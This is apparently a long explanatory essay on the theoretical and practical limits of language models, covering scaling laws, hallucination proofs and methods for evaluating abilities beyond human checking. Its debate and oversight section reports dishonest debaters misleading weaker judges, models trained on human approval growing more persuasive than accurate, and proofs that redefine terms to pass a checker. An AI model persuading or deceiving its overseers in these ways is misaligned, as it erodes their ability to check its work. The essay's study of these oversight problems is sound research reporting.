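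In 2023 the computer scientist Dale Schuurmans showed that an existing language model, with its weights unchanged, could simulate a universal Turing machine when given an external memory. A universal Turing machine can run any program, so the only limits on what such a system can compute are the ones that apply to every computer.

This universality result is weaker than it sounds, because a home computer from 1980 with unlimited storage is also universal, and someone would still need to write the right program for it. Theory does give an upper bound on what a transformer can do when it answers at once. But for difficult work, people give these models tools, memory and time, and theory then gives almost no information about which tasks a model will manage.

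### Do errors accumulate until every long answer fails?

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, has argued that language models are bound to fail at long outputs. If each token has a probability e of being wrong, the probability that all n tokens are right is

P = (1 − e)^n

Suppose a model that generates text one token at a time has a 1% chance of error on each token, independent of the others, and any error makes the whole answer wrong. A 100-token answer then has a 37% chance of being right, and a 1,000-token answer has a 0.004% chance. *Infinite Time Turing Machines and their Applications* (2025) accepts this decline as a fundamental limitation of such models.

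The formula assumes that errors are independent, that every token matters and that the model never corrects a mistake. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, dispute the first two assumptions. They cite studies in which only 5 to 10% of tokens depended on text much earlier in the sequence, while the rest became easier to predict as the text went on. If only 50 of the 1,000 tokens can go wrong, the chance of a correct answer rises to 61%. But if the share stays at 5%, an answer of 10,000 tokens has 500 risky ones and a 0.7% chance of being correct. The decline is slower but still exponential. It stops being exponential only if the number of risky tokens grows more slowly than the text, which Arbuzov and colleagues believe often happens.

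Dependence between errors can also make things worse than the formula predicts. *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (2025) found the same steep drop in accuracy on repetitive tasks as Raju and Netrapalli did. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) describes one possible cause. If every earlier mistake makes later ones more likely by an amount c, the chance of failure at step t is roughly

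q_t = q(1 + c)^(t − 1)

With q at 0.1% and c at 1%, it reaches about 2% by step 300. The paper offers this as a rough picture and doesn't fit it to data.

*Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) derives a ceiling on long outputs. Its most important assumption is that later tokens never undo an earlier error. For code, it suggests measuring error by the number of failed tests. But an agent can reduce that number by running its program, reading the error message and replacing the faulty function, so the assumption is false for the paper's own example.

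*Intrinsic Stability Limits of Autoregressive Reasoning* (2026) reaches a conclusion that fits better with what engineers do. In its model, a single long chain of reasoning deteriorates exponentially, but a chain cut into short segments with a fresh start for each one remains stable. Meyerson and colleagues used this arrangement for their million-move tower. Their voting formula also shows how cheaply it extends to longer tasks. To complete n steps with 99% probability, the winning answer needs a lead of about

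k = ln(100n) / ln(p / (1 − p))

votes at each step, where p is the chance that a single answer is right. With p = 0.99, a task a million times as long as the tower needs a lead of about seven votes instead of four. John von Neumann used redundancy in a similar way in the 1950s to show that a computer could work reliably with unreliable parts.

Voting fails if the model gives the same wrong answer most of the time. Someone also has to divide the task into steps. So LeCun's formula describes a real weakness of systems that write long answers without checking them, but it doesn't prove that language models in general must fail at long tasks.

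LeCun had not changed his conclusion by September 2026, when Alliancy's *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* reported that he considers language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence. He argues more broadly that text conveys too little about the physical world, and that an intelligent system needs an internal model to predict the results of its actions. He could be right about this even if the formula proves nothing, but it is a forecast about which methods will work, and experiments will have to settle it.

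### Must language models state falsehoods?

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, prove that every language model must hallucinate if people use it as a general problem solver. Their argument is similar to the halting problem proof. They number all the possible models and all the questions, then define the true answer to question 1 as something model 1 doesn't give, the true answer to question 2 as something neither model 1 nor model 2 gives, and so on. Model 5, for example, is then wrong on question 5 and every question after it.

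The proof applies to every computer program that answers questions. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) takes it to show that models need outside help, such as retrieval systems that look up documents. But a model combined with a retrieval system is also a computer program, so the proof applies to it too.

It also doesn't show how often errors will occur. Suzuki and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, argue that a model can be wrong on infinitely many questions and still almost never be wrong in practice. Suppose people ask question 1 half of the time, question 2 a quarter of the time, and so on. A model that is right on the first thirty questions and wrong on all the others would make about one error per billion questions asked.

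Kalai and Vempala's *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) uses statistics instead, and its result is closer to the errors that users see. Suppose a training text states many people's birthdays, and 20% of these statements appear only once. By a rule that Alan Turing and I. J. Good devised, that share is a good estimate of the chance that the next statement from the same source will be new. A calibrated model, whose probabilities match how often things occur, should therefore give about 20% of its probability to birthdays it has never seen. But it can only guess among 365 days for a person it hasn't read about, so nearly all of those statements will be false.

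In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) extend this approach to models that answer questions, including ones that reason or search. They show that the usual training objectives produce errors even if the training data contain none, and their analysis doesn't assume transformers or next-word prediction. When they asked three popular models for the title of Kalai's dissertation, none gave the right title or year.

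The definitions in these proofs are unusual. *Innovation* (2026) points out that in Kalai and Vempala's framework, a "fact" is any statement that the source of the training documents could produce. By this definition, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it says something absent from Wikipedia, even if it is a new and correct theorem.

A model can avoid falsehoods by declining to answer, but Xu and colleagues count any departure from the correct answer as a hallucination, including "I don't know". A program that always prints "I don't know" never says anything false in the ordinary sense. In the birthday example, a model that declines whenever it has no information can answer the other questions correctly and make no false claims, but it is no longer calibrated, because it no longer imitates its source.

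To do this, a model has to recognise what it doesn't know, and its training has to reward it for saying so. A test that gives one point for a right answer and nothing otherwise rewards guessing, since even a 1% chance of being right is worth more than declining. Suppose the test instead deducts t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. A model with a probability p of being right then expects to gain

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

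which is positive only if p is greater than t. With t at 75%, a wrong answer costs three points, and guessing pays only for a model that is more than 75% sure.

The proofs therefore show that a model without the necessary information must either answer without knowing or decline to answer, whatever its design. They don't show that models must keep making false statements.

### Scaling laws

None of these proofs predicts how capable a larger model will be. The best quantitative guide is an empirical formula that Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published in 2022:

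L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, a model's average error in predicting the next token. N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network) and D is the number of tokens of training text. The researchers trained more than 400 models and got the best fit with E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. The computation required is roughly proportional to N times D. The table starts from DeepMind's Chinchilla model and increases N and D by the same factor.

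| Computing | Parameters | Training tokens | Predicted loss | Excess over E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1.94 | 0.25 |
| 100 times as much | 700 billion | 14 trillion | 1.81 | 0.12 |
| 10,000 times as much | 7 trillion | 140 trillion | 1.75 | 0.06 |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | Unlimited | 1.69 | 0 |

In this range, each halving of the excess takes about a hundred times as much computing. No accepted theory derives the exponents, which come from fitting curves to models much smaller than today's. The floor E is uncertain too. In 2024, researchers at Epoch AI refitted the formula to data recovered from DeepMind's published charts and estimated E at 1.82. With their constants, the excess for Chinchilla is about 0.16, more than a third smaller than with DeepMind's.

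E is the error that the formula predicts would remain with unlimited parameters and unlimited text of the same kind. Some error has to remain because earlier words don't fully determine later ones, such as the name a novelist gives a character. A loss of 1.69 is equivalent to choosing among about five equally likely tokens. A different collection of text would have a different E.

This floor on prediction error does not limit how capable a model can become. Some text contains a very long number followed by its prime factors. A perfect predictor would have to factor the number, which no person or computer can do quickly today. A model that reached the floor on human text would therefore have abilities far beyond those of the people who wrote it.

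### From loss to ability

Because loss is an average over all tokens, a large change in ability can have little effect on it. Suppose one token in a thousand is the answer to a calculation, and the probability a model gives the right answer rises from 10% to 90%. The loss on those tokens falls by 2.2, but the average loss falls by only 0.002.

*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reviewed existing attempts to predict task scores from loss. After a suitable transformation, the results closely followed a straight line in only 39% of cases. Seemingly harmless changes to an experiment could change the trend completely. On some tasks larger models do worse, and on others performance falls with size before it improves. For example, when researchers asked models to end a familiar saying with an unusual word, larger models were more likely than smaller ones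 to write the usual ending.

*Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) describes a more encouraging pattern, in which models trained on the same text have similar abilities if their loss is equal, even when they differ in size, design or how they divide text into tokens. This helps developers compare designs trained on the same text, but it is less useful for predicting the next generation of models, because developers change the text too.

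*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) trains a neural network, instead of using a simple formula, to predict a model's future scores from its past scores and its losses on individual tokens. Over 66 tasks, this did 44% better than the usual method of fitting an S-shaped curve to average loss. Such a predictor can be useful without explaining anything, but as with other learned systems, nobody knows how well it will work for models unlike the ones it learned from.

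### Running out of text, computing and rewards

Villalobos, Ho and colleagues estimated in *Will we run out of data?* (2024) that there are about 300 trillion tokens of usable public text written by people, and that developers would use it all up between 2026 and 2032. In DeepMind's formula, the text term would add 0.04 to the loss of a model trained on all of it, compared with 0.16 for Chinchilla. A shortage of new text would therefore leave only a little avoidable error, though nobody can say how much ability a model would gain if that error were removed. Developers can also reuse text. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues found in 2023 that training on the same text up to four times was almost as good as using new text, but that further repetition soon stopped helping.

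The formula implies a harsher limit on computing. If a training run costs a billion dollars, halving the excess loss twice would cost ten trillion at constant prices, about a third of a year's output of the US economy. But prices and methods change. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that better methods had been halving the computing needed to reach a given loss about every eight months. At that rate, a hundredfold saving takes about four and a half years. The cost could therefore stop developers from scaling up one training method while they continue to find better ones.

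Reinforcement learning has a different bottleneck. When a program marks each attempt only as right or wrong, the attempt provides at most

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits of information, where p is the model's chance of success. This is one bit if the model succeeds half the time, 0.08 bits if it succeeds once in a hundred attempts, and nothing if it never succeeds. An agent may write 100,000 tokens to earn that one bit, whereas ordinary text gives it something to learn from at every token. Rewards for partial progress, or easier tasks to begin with, can loosen this limit.

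Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning gives language models new abilities. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, let models try each problem many times. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models solved more problems when given enough attempts. This suggests that training made rare successes common without adding new ones. Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025), in *ProRL*, trained a small model for much longer and on more varied tasks. Their model solved some problems that the original never solved, however many attempts it had. AlphaZero, which began with random moves, also shows that reinforcement learning can in principle go far beyond its starting point. But every chess game ends with a clear result, which most work lacks.

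Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 hours of processor time to measure how scores rise with training. The scores followed S-shaped curves that levelled off at different ceilings for different training recipes, and the researchers could estimate a ceiling from the early part of a run. This is the closest thing the field has to a predictable limit on a method, but each estimate applies to one recipe on one set of tasks.

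### Does the lack of a theory favour either side?

People who think known ceilings are artefacts can point out that the theoretical ceilings apply to narrower systems than critics supposed. Minsky and Papert's theorem covers networks with local detectors, the TC⁰ result covers models that answer immediately, and LeCun's formula covers models that write without correcting themselves. Opponents can reply that no theory guarantees further progress either, because scaling laws are fitted curves that are only weakly linked to ability.

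Both points are correct, but neither shows whether a limit is near. Given how long two experts needed to understand the perceptron, researchers would probably lack a theory of what large trained networks can do whether the limit is near or far, so the lack of one isn't evidence for either. The perceptron's history doesn't favour either side much, because Minsky and Papert's guess that extra layers would be sterile was wrong, and the Navy's expectations were also wrong for decades.

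The lack of a theory should therefore make people less confident both in claims that mathematics has proved language models can't reach some level of ability and in claims that scaling laws guarantee they will. Evidence about how close models are to a limit has to come from measured performance.

A limit that applies only to a particular method can still last a long time. Seventeen years passed between *Perceptrons* and the work that popularised backpropagation, and another 26 before networks with many layers won the main competition in image recognition. For most of that time, knowing that a better network was possible in principle was of little use to an engineer who needed a machine to recognise objects in photographs.

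## How can ability be tested where no human has done the task or can check it?

Most benchmarks need someone who already knows the right answers, or has at least done the tasks. Beyond that point, evaluators have to find something else that a person or a program can check. For some questions, they can still check the complete answer. For others, they may only be able to check whether two answers contradict each other, or judge which of two opposing arguments is more convincing.

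### Problems that nobody has solved

Evaluators can use an unsolved problem as a test if its answer is easier to check than to find. Epoch AI maintains a set called FrontierMath: Open Problems, in which a purpose-built program checks each proposed solution. One problem is to find a curve with a rare combination of properties. Nobody knows of such a curve, but a program can check whether a proposed one has those properties.

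A failure on one of these problems is hard to interpret because the object it asks for may not exist. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom cite an estimate that 10 to 40% of the 50 problems have no solution of the required form, so a perfect system might score only 60 to 90%. Most open problems ask instead for a proof of a general statement, which no program can confirm by examining one object.

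Adamczewski and Bloom avoid both difficulties by asking systems to prove or disprove statements in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a mathematical argument. The mathematician Paul Erdős posed the problems they use. Bloom runs a website that catalogues Erdős's problems, 652 of which were still open in August 2026. He chose 68 statements that seemed especially interesting and difficult, each of which would merit a paper in a high-level journal if a person settled it.

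Five models each had one attempt at every statement, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours. They had mathematical software and an offline library of 476,000 papers, but no internet access. GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. The test used a fixed list of statements and reported every result, whereas companies that announce AI proofs usually leave out the failed attempts.

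Epoch also gave Astra further attempts, often with larger budgets and different software. The table combines them with the first run.

| Problem | Successful attempts | Cost of each solution |
|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |
| 56 others | 0 of 172 | |

Problem 1 dates from 1931. It concerns sets of n whole numbers in which no two groups have the same sum. Powers of two have this property, so for n = 4 the set 1, 2, 4 and 8 works. The set 3, 5, 6 and 7 also works, and its largest number is smaller. Erdős conjectured that the largest number is always at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. Astra proved that no such fraction exists.

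The repeated attempts also make the comparison between models more convincing. Astra solved problems 74 and 126 every time, so a model of equal ability would very probably have solved them on its single attempt. Without the repeated attempts, two successes against none in 68 attempts could easily be luck.

The first run cost about $20,000, or $10,000 per solved problem. All the attempts together cost over $220,000 and solved five problems, or about $44,000 per solved problem.

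These scores are lower bounds on mathematical ability and may greatly understate it, because a model can find a correct argument but run out of money while translating it into Lean. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes an earlier AI solution to another Erdős problem. The written proof took 18 pages and the Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because the argument relied on a deep theorem that nobody had yet translated into Lean.

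### Why an open problem works only once

Models may learn published solutions in training. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems by 29 October, many of them in a single release from OpenAI. None of the models Epoch had tested by then had a published knowledge cutoff later than June, so their scores are not inflated by these solutions. For models with later cutoffs, Epoch can leave out problems solved before the cutoff and compare all models on the rest.

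This removes the leaked answers but also makes the test harder, because it drops the problems that proved solvable. Without problems 74 and 126, a new model exactly as able as Astra would score zero. To compare the two fairly, Epoch would have to recompute Astra's score on the smaller set, and it would also be zero. The scores would then no longer show that either model was better than GPT-5.5.

The difficulty of an open problem is also unknown in advance. Evaluators can time people on a solved problem, or see which models get it right, but for an open problem they have only a record of failed attempts, which can be misleading. Erdős and two colleagues suspected that problem 74 had the opposite answer to the one Astra found, and people who try to prove a false statement will fail even if the true answer is easy to prove. Other problems on the list may need ideas that are a century away, and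 a few might be impossible to settle from the usual axioms.

A few failed attempts are also weak evidence of how hard a problem is. If a model has a one in three chance of solving a problem on each attempt, it will fail five times in a row 13% of the time. So the 56 problems that Astra failed repeatedly may include some that it could solve with more attempts.

The First Proof project uses research problems that its contributors have solved but not published, which guarantees that each has an answer and that no model has read it. eWeek's *OpenAI Just Solved 5 of 10 ‘Impossible’ Math Problems* reports that eleven mathematicians supplied ten problems for the first round and allowed one week to solve them. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) reports that the company ran an internal model on all ten. OpenAI's own experts judged the written proofs, and the company first claimed six likely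 solutions, then reduced this to five because one proof that had looked right was wrong. Each problem can also be used only once, and the problems cannot measure ability beyond that of the contributors.

### What a Lean proof guarantees

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, covering 372 groups of results in most areas of mathematics. *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* (International Business Times) reports that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant enough. According to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), OpenAI claims complete solutions in 63% of the 372 cases and solutions of special cases in another 27%. The 63% comes to about 234 claimed complete solutions, or about 6% of the problems posed.

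Only 42% of the results have a complete Lean proof. Such a proof guarantees that the formal statement follows from Lean's axioms, unless the checking program has a bug. Evaluators can accept it without trusting the model or understanding its argument, but they have to guard against tricks, such as a proof that redefines a term to make the conjecture trivially true. Epoch used a checker called Comparator, which rejects any submission that changes a definition, adds an axiom or leaves a gap.

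A formal proof is only as useful as the formal statement it proves, which may not mean what the mathematician meant. In Lean, for example, subtracting one natural number from another never gives a result below zero, so 3 − 5 = 0. Someone who forgot this could formalize a hard conjecture as an easy one. Ordinary mathematical language can also be ambiguous. Adamczewski and Bloom describe an earlier project in which an AI agent worked on a problem about the "density" of a set, a word with several definitions. The agent disproved the statement under one definition and proved it under a second, and it is still open under a third.

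Leech and colleagues wrote on 10 October that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements in OpenAI's release matched the original problems. Checking this takes much less time than reading the proofs, but it requires someone who knows both Lean and the field.

The Lean proof may also differ from the paper it accompanies. In September OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid motion always have well-behaved solutions. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the Lean proof does not correspond to the written one. Hansen believes that the Lean code solves the problem, and OpenAI says that the model may have found two different proofs. If so, the Lean check supports the claim that the model solved the problem, but it does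 not show that the paper's argument is correct.

Readers depend on ordinary review for the results without a complete Lean proof. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) notes the repository's warning that "some of the unformalized results could have issues". OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day because one sign error had invalidated an argument in the first and a construction used in the other two, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). It revised 14 more, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*. Leech and colleagues consider such repairs normal in advanced mathematics. Three withdrawals out of 722 is a low rate, but it reflects only errors found by then, and most of the papers had probably had few readers.

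On 26 October OpenAI said that its model had proved that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, exists as a consistent mathematical object. Hindustan Times reports that the company is withholding the 1,147-page proof while a committee of five physicists examines it. Until outsiders can read the proof, they can't check it or use it to measure the model's ability.

Even a correct proof does not show how original the model was. Experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results in an earlier OpenAI paper used ideas from the recent literature without proper citation. Combining known ideas can still solve an old problem, but someone who wants to know whether AI can produce new ideas has to trace where each step came from, which Lean can't do.

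### Contests between programs

Some tasks can be scored even when nobody knows the best possible score. The strongest chess programs have beaten every human for years, and programmers give them Elo ratings from games against each other. The rules determine who won, so no human has to understand the moves. Computers have also worked out the correct result of every position with seven pieces or fewer. Evaluators can test a program against these known results, even when the winning line is hundreds of moves long and no grandmaster can explain it.

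Strength against familiar opponents may not carry over to unfamiliar ones. In 2023 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues reported that they had trained a program to beat KataGo, one of the strongest programs for the board game Go. Their program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo, with KataGo set to play far better than any human. Yet amateurs could easily beat their program. It had found a type of position that KataGo misjudged, a weakness that years of games between strong programs had not exposed.

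### What does a 1% improvement cost?

METR (2026) proposed a measure for tasks in which people and AI agents try to improve a number. The *expenditure horizon* is the amount of money at which an agent and human experts achieve the same improvement. Write A(x) for the agent's improvement after spending x dollars and H(x) for the humans'. The horizon is the x at which

A(x) = H(x)

At smaller budgets the agent is the better buy, and at larger ones people are.

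METR tried this on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed quality as fast as possible on eight Nvidia H100 chips. Between May 2024 and April 2026, contestants reduced the time from about 45 minutes to under two, and nobody knows the shortest possible time.

To estimate H, METR interviewed two leading contestants, who recalled spending about 140 hours on six improvements worth 9.8% in total. Combined with an AI judge's estimates for the other improvements, this suggested about 16 hours per 1%. At $150 an hour, that is $2,400, which METR rounded to $2,500.

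Six models then tried to improve a record of about 86 seconds from March 2026, with up to $10,000 for each run. Claude Opus 4.8 made training about 1.5% faster and GPT-5.5 about 1%, which gave horizons of $3,300 and $2,300. The apparent gains of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 came from chance variation in training times and disappeared when METR reran their solutions.

The horizon depends heavily on the estimated cost of human work.

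| Assumed human cost of a 1% improvement | Horizon of Claude Opus 4.8 | Horizon of GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

If the assumed human cost is ten times higher, Opus 4.8's horizon is 120 times longer and the ranking of the two models reverses. METR believes it has probably underestimated the human cost, because the contestants also drew on published research and many hours of casual discussion. The size of the improvement is a more reliable result than the horizon. A 1.5% gain is equivalent to one or two typical human contributions, in a contest that people have put an estimated $250,000 of work into.

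The measure also stops working for a sufficiently capable agent, because it depends on the agent's progress slowing down sooner than people's. If an agent stays ahead at every budget, the two curves never cross and the agent has no horizon. The horizon can therefore show that an agent is still behind experts at large budgets, but not how far ahead of them a better agent is. For such an agent, evaluators could instead compare how much each side spends to gain a further 1%, which needs no crossing point.

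METR tested no model newer than Opus 4.8, which several later models have since surpassed. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* covers some of these later models in a related contest with different rules. Lower scores are better in that contest, where the starting score was 3,290 and the human record was 2,600. Claude Fable 5 reached 2,726, closing 82% of the gap, compared with 39% for Opus 4.8 and 8% for GPT-5.5. Prime Intellect ran these tests itself, and Fable 5 had almost nine days, longer than any other model. After 24 hours it had closed about 41% of the gap. METR's figures for mid-2026 probably understate what agents can do now, though the two contests are too different to convert scores between them.

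### Contradictions without an answer key

When no one can check an answer, people may still notice that two answers can't both be right. Suppose a model gives a 60% chance that a law will pass by 2030, and in a separate conversation a 60% chance that it won't. The two estimates should add up to 100% but add up to 120%, so at least one is wrong by 10 points or more, whatever the true probability is.

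In 2023, Lukas Fluri, Daniel Paleka and Florian Tramèr tested AI models for inconsistencies, which can be found without knowing the correct answers. They found that a chess program far stronger than any human gave opposite evaluations of positions that were equivalent under the rules. GPT-4 predicted that some sports records would get worse over time, which is impossible. A model deciding on bail sometimes released a defendant only after the researchers had added a crime to their record.

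In a 2024 follow-up, Paleka and colleagues measured how bad a contradiction is by the profit it would guarantee a gambler. In the example, the gambler sells the model a ticket that pays $1 if the law passes and another that pays $1 if it doesn't, at 60 cents each. The gambler collects $1.20 and has to pay out $1 on one of the tickets, which leaves 20 cents. They found that models with fewer contradictions tended to forecast more accurately on questions whose answers were already known. That gives some reason to trust the method for questions about the distant future.

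These tests are unusual because they can put an upper limit on a model's accuracy in the test, since each contradiction proves that it made an error. The model may still be capable of more, because another prompt might remove the contradictions. Consistency also doesn't show that a model is right. A forecaster that answers 50% to every yes-or-no question gives consistent odds that a law will pass and that it won't, and a model with a false but coherent theory of economics could pass every check.

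### What correct solutions to easy tasks reveal

*Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) examines whether models that get full marks on an easy test still differ in how they reach the answers, and whether that difference predicts how they will do on harder tasks.

The researchers recreated saturation using past models and benchmarks in science, mathematics, programming and cybersecurity. They grouped the models by half-year of release. For each new group, the saturated benchmark consisted of the tasks that the three best models of the previous half-year had all solved. They used item response theory to measure the new models' actual ability on the remaining, harder tasks. The researchers gave the methods under test only transcripts (records of the reasoning, tool use and answer) from easy tasks that the models had solved.

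The best method had a language model compare two transcripts at a time and judge which showed more ability. Older models, whose ability the researchers already knew, provided the scale. For 16 models from late 2025 and early 2026, the average squared error was 0.26, compared with 1.37 for predictions based on the saturated scores alone, which is the 5.3-fold reduction the paper reports. The typical error before squaring fell less, from about 1.2 units of ability to 0.5.

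The paper also compares its judges with a weak baseline. Perfect scores can't distinguish models, so the baseline gave each new model the average ability of models from the previous half-year. New models are usually better than that average, so a forecast that extended the recent trend would also have beaten the baseline. The paper does not compare its judges with such a forecast. When subjects are considered separately, the improvement was statistically clear only in programming and cybersecurity.

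The method failed badly when reasoning models arrived in early 2025. In mathematics, the average squared error was 0.24 for the three conventional models of that period and 6.20 for the five reasoning models. The judges placed the reasoning models 2.1 to 3.0 units too low. With a slope of 1, this underestimates their odds of solving a hard task by a factor of 8 to 20. Hiding the reasoning text from the judges roughly halved the error, though this difference could be due to chance.

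This method missed a large jump in ability by a new kind of model, which is when an evaluator would most want a warning. It assumes that new models show their ability in the same way as old ones, and evaluators can check that only by testing the new models on harder tasks. Hiding the models' reasoning from the judges also made errors three to four times larger in programming, cybersecurity and science, and the companies with the strongest models usually don't publish that reasoning. Even without it, the judges beat the baseline for all six closed models that the researchers tried in programming. The method can identify models that deserve more testing, but a low estimate is no evidence that a model is safe.

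### Asking experts

Much valuable work has neither a checkable answer nor a numerical score, so someone has to judge its quality. Adamczewski and Bloom write that in the second round of First Proof, the organisers ran four AI systems themselves and had thirty experts referee the 39 resulting proofs. Two or three referees read each proof without knowing its source. On seven of the ten problems, at least one proof received a passing grade. The referees could recognise when a proof was mostly correct and its gap repairable, whereas Lean would reject such a proof. But experts would have to referee a new set of proofs for every new system.

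Peter Kirgis and colleagues tested more open-ended work in July 2026, in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers ended similarly.

The original researchers know better than anyone what a good answer to their question requires, but they may undervalue an approach different from their own. Two cases can't establish how often agents fail, but they show that a system can run a whole research project and produce nothing that the field's experts accept. METR's staff reached a similar verdict on evaluations that models had designed.

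Experts can also explain why a result has little value. METR asked the maintainer of the NanoGPT speedrun to review the changes made by Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. He would have accepted about 70% of them, and praised one change to how the program loads its data. But he described most of the work as "fiddling with knobs" that would be less useful for other models. He rejected a change that stopped training as soon as the model reached the target, because it was too closely fitted to this contest. Training time alone doesn't distinguish such changes from lasting improvements.

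Experts can review a result only as far as they can follow the argument. A result beyond their understanding looks much like a confused one, so a rejection becomes weaker evidence of failure as systems improve. Reviewers can partly compensate by asking for consequences they can test, such as the predicted outcome of an experiment.

### Can a weaker judge reach the right verdict?

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018 that people could judge systems more capable than themselves by having two of them debate. Each system argues for a different answer, and a person decides who won. They hoped that recognising a flaw after someone has pointed it out would be much easier than finding it.

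Suppose one debater claims that 1,024 numbers add up to 51,300 and the other denies it. The first must state a total for each half of the list, and the judge checks that the two totals add up to 51,300. If the overall total is wrong, at least one of the half totals must be wrong too, and the opponent chooses which half to dispute. They then divide the disputed half and repeat the process. After ten rounds only one number is left, and the judge looks it up. The judge has tested a sum of 1,024 numbers with ten small additions and one look at the list.

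This depends on the opponent being able to find the wrong half. In 2020 Beth Barnes and Christiano described arguments where the opponent can't. A dishonest debater can break a false claim into so many plausible steps that the honest debater knows there is a mistake somewhere but can't say where. Researchers have since proposed debate rules that should prevent this, but their proofs rely on assumptions about how sensitive an argument is to small errors.

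Experiments use questions with known answers, so researchers can check the judges' verdicts. In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues gave debaters a story that the judges couldn't see. Human judges answered 88% of questions about the story correctly after a debate, compared with 60% without a debate. For weaker AI judges, the figures were 76% and 48%. The debaters could quote the text, and the judges could see which quotations were genuine.

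Much of that benefit came from passages the judges could not otherwise read. Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind found in 2024 that debate clearly helped weak AI judges when the debaters had information the judges lacked. When the judges had the same information but less skill, the results were mixed, and some judges did about as well answering alone. Debate did work better than advice from a single system that might be arguing for the wrong answer. A person assessing a superhuman system is in the same position as the judges who lacked skill rather than information.

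Joshua Engels and colleagues estimated in 2025 how quickly oversight gets harder as a system becomes stronger than its overseer. An overseer 400 Elo points weaker than the system succeeded in about 52% of debates and about 10% of games in which it had to find hidden flaws in computer code. The results depend on the rules of each game, so they don't give a general success rate.

Systems may also learn to persuade their judges instead of informing them. Jiaxin Wen and colleagues found in 2024 that human judges accepted a model's wrong answers more often after it had standard training on human approval. This happened on both reading questions and programming tasks. The training improved the model's persuasiveness more than its accuracy.

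AI systems can also assist or replace judges, but people need to check their verdicts against a better source. METR had Claude Opus 4.6 estimate the hours people had spent on each NanoGPT improvement. METR could ask the contestants about six of the improvements, and the AI's total for those was 37% too low. In one case the contestant remembered 40 hours of reading and experiments, while the AI saw only a short code change and estimated about seven. METR used the interviews to correct the other estimates. Where nobody can provide such a check, an evaluator has to assume that a judge is as accurate as on the questions that can be checked.

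| Method | What someone can check | What the result supports | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open problems with a checking program | The proposed object | A lower bound on ability | A solution may not exist |
| Formal proof | Every step from axioms to statement | A lower bound on ability | The formal statement may differ from the intended one |
| Games between programs | Who won | A lower bound relative to the opponents | New opponents may expose hidden weaknesses |
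| Expenditure horizon | The measured improvement and its cost | The budget at which people catch up with an agent | Human costs are uncertain, and the curves may never cross |
| Consistency checks | Whether answers contradict each other | An upper bound on accuracy in that test | Consistent answers can all be wrong |
| Transcripts of easy tasks | How a model solved tasks with known answers | An estimate of ability at harder tasks | New kinds of model may show their ability differently |
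| Expert review | Whatever the experts can follow | A judgement of quality | It is slow, and experts may not recognise work beyond their own ability |
| Debate | The points that the debaters dispute | A verdict whose accuracy is known only for questions with answers | A skilled debater may mislead the judge |

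## What can still be forecast once tests no longer bound a model?

Most forecasts of AI progress extend a trend in past measurements. The newest measurements affect these forecasts most because they set the starting point and show any recent change of pace. They are also the least precise, because people design tests for the models they already know, and the newest models are the most likely to exceed what those tests can measure.

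### What a score beyond the limit is worth

Statisticians call a measurement censored if it shows only that a quantity exceeds some value. If a bathroom scale stops at 150 kg and its needle is at the maximum, the person on it weighs at least 150 kg. METR's result for Claude Mythos Preview is close to being censored, since its confidence interval ran from 8.5 to 55 hours on a task suite that is reliable only up to 16 hours.

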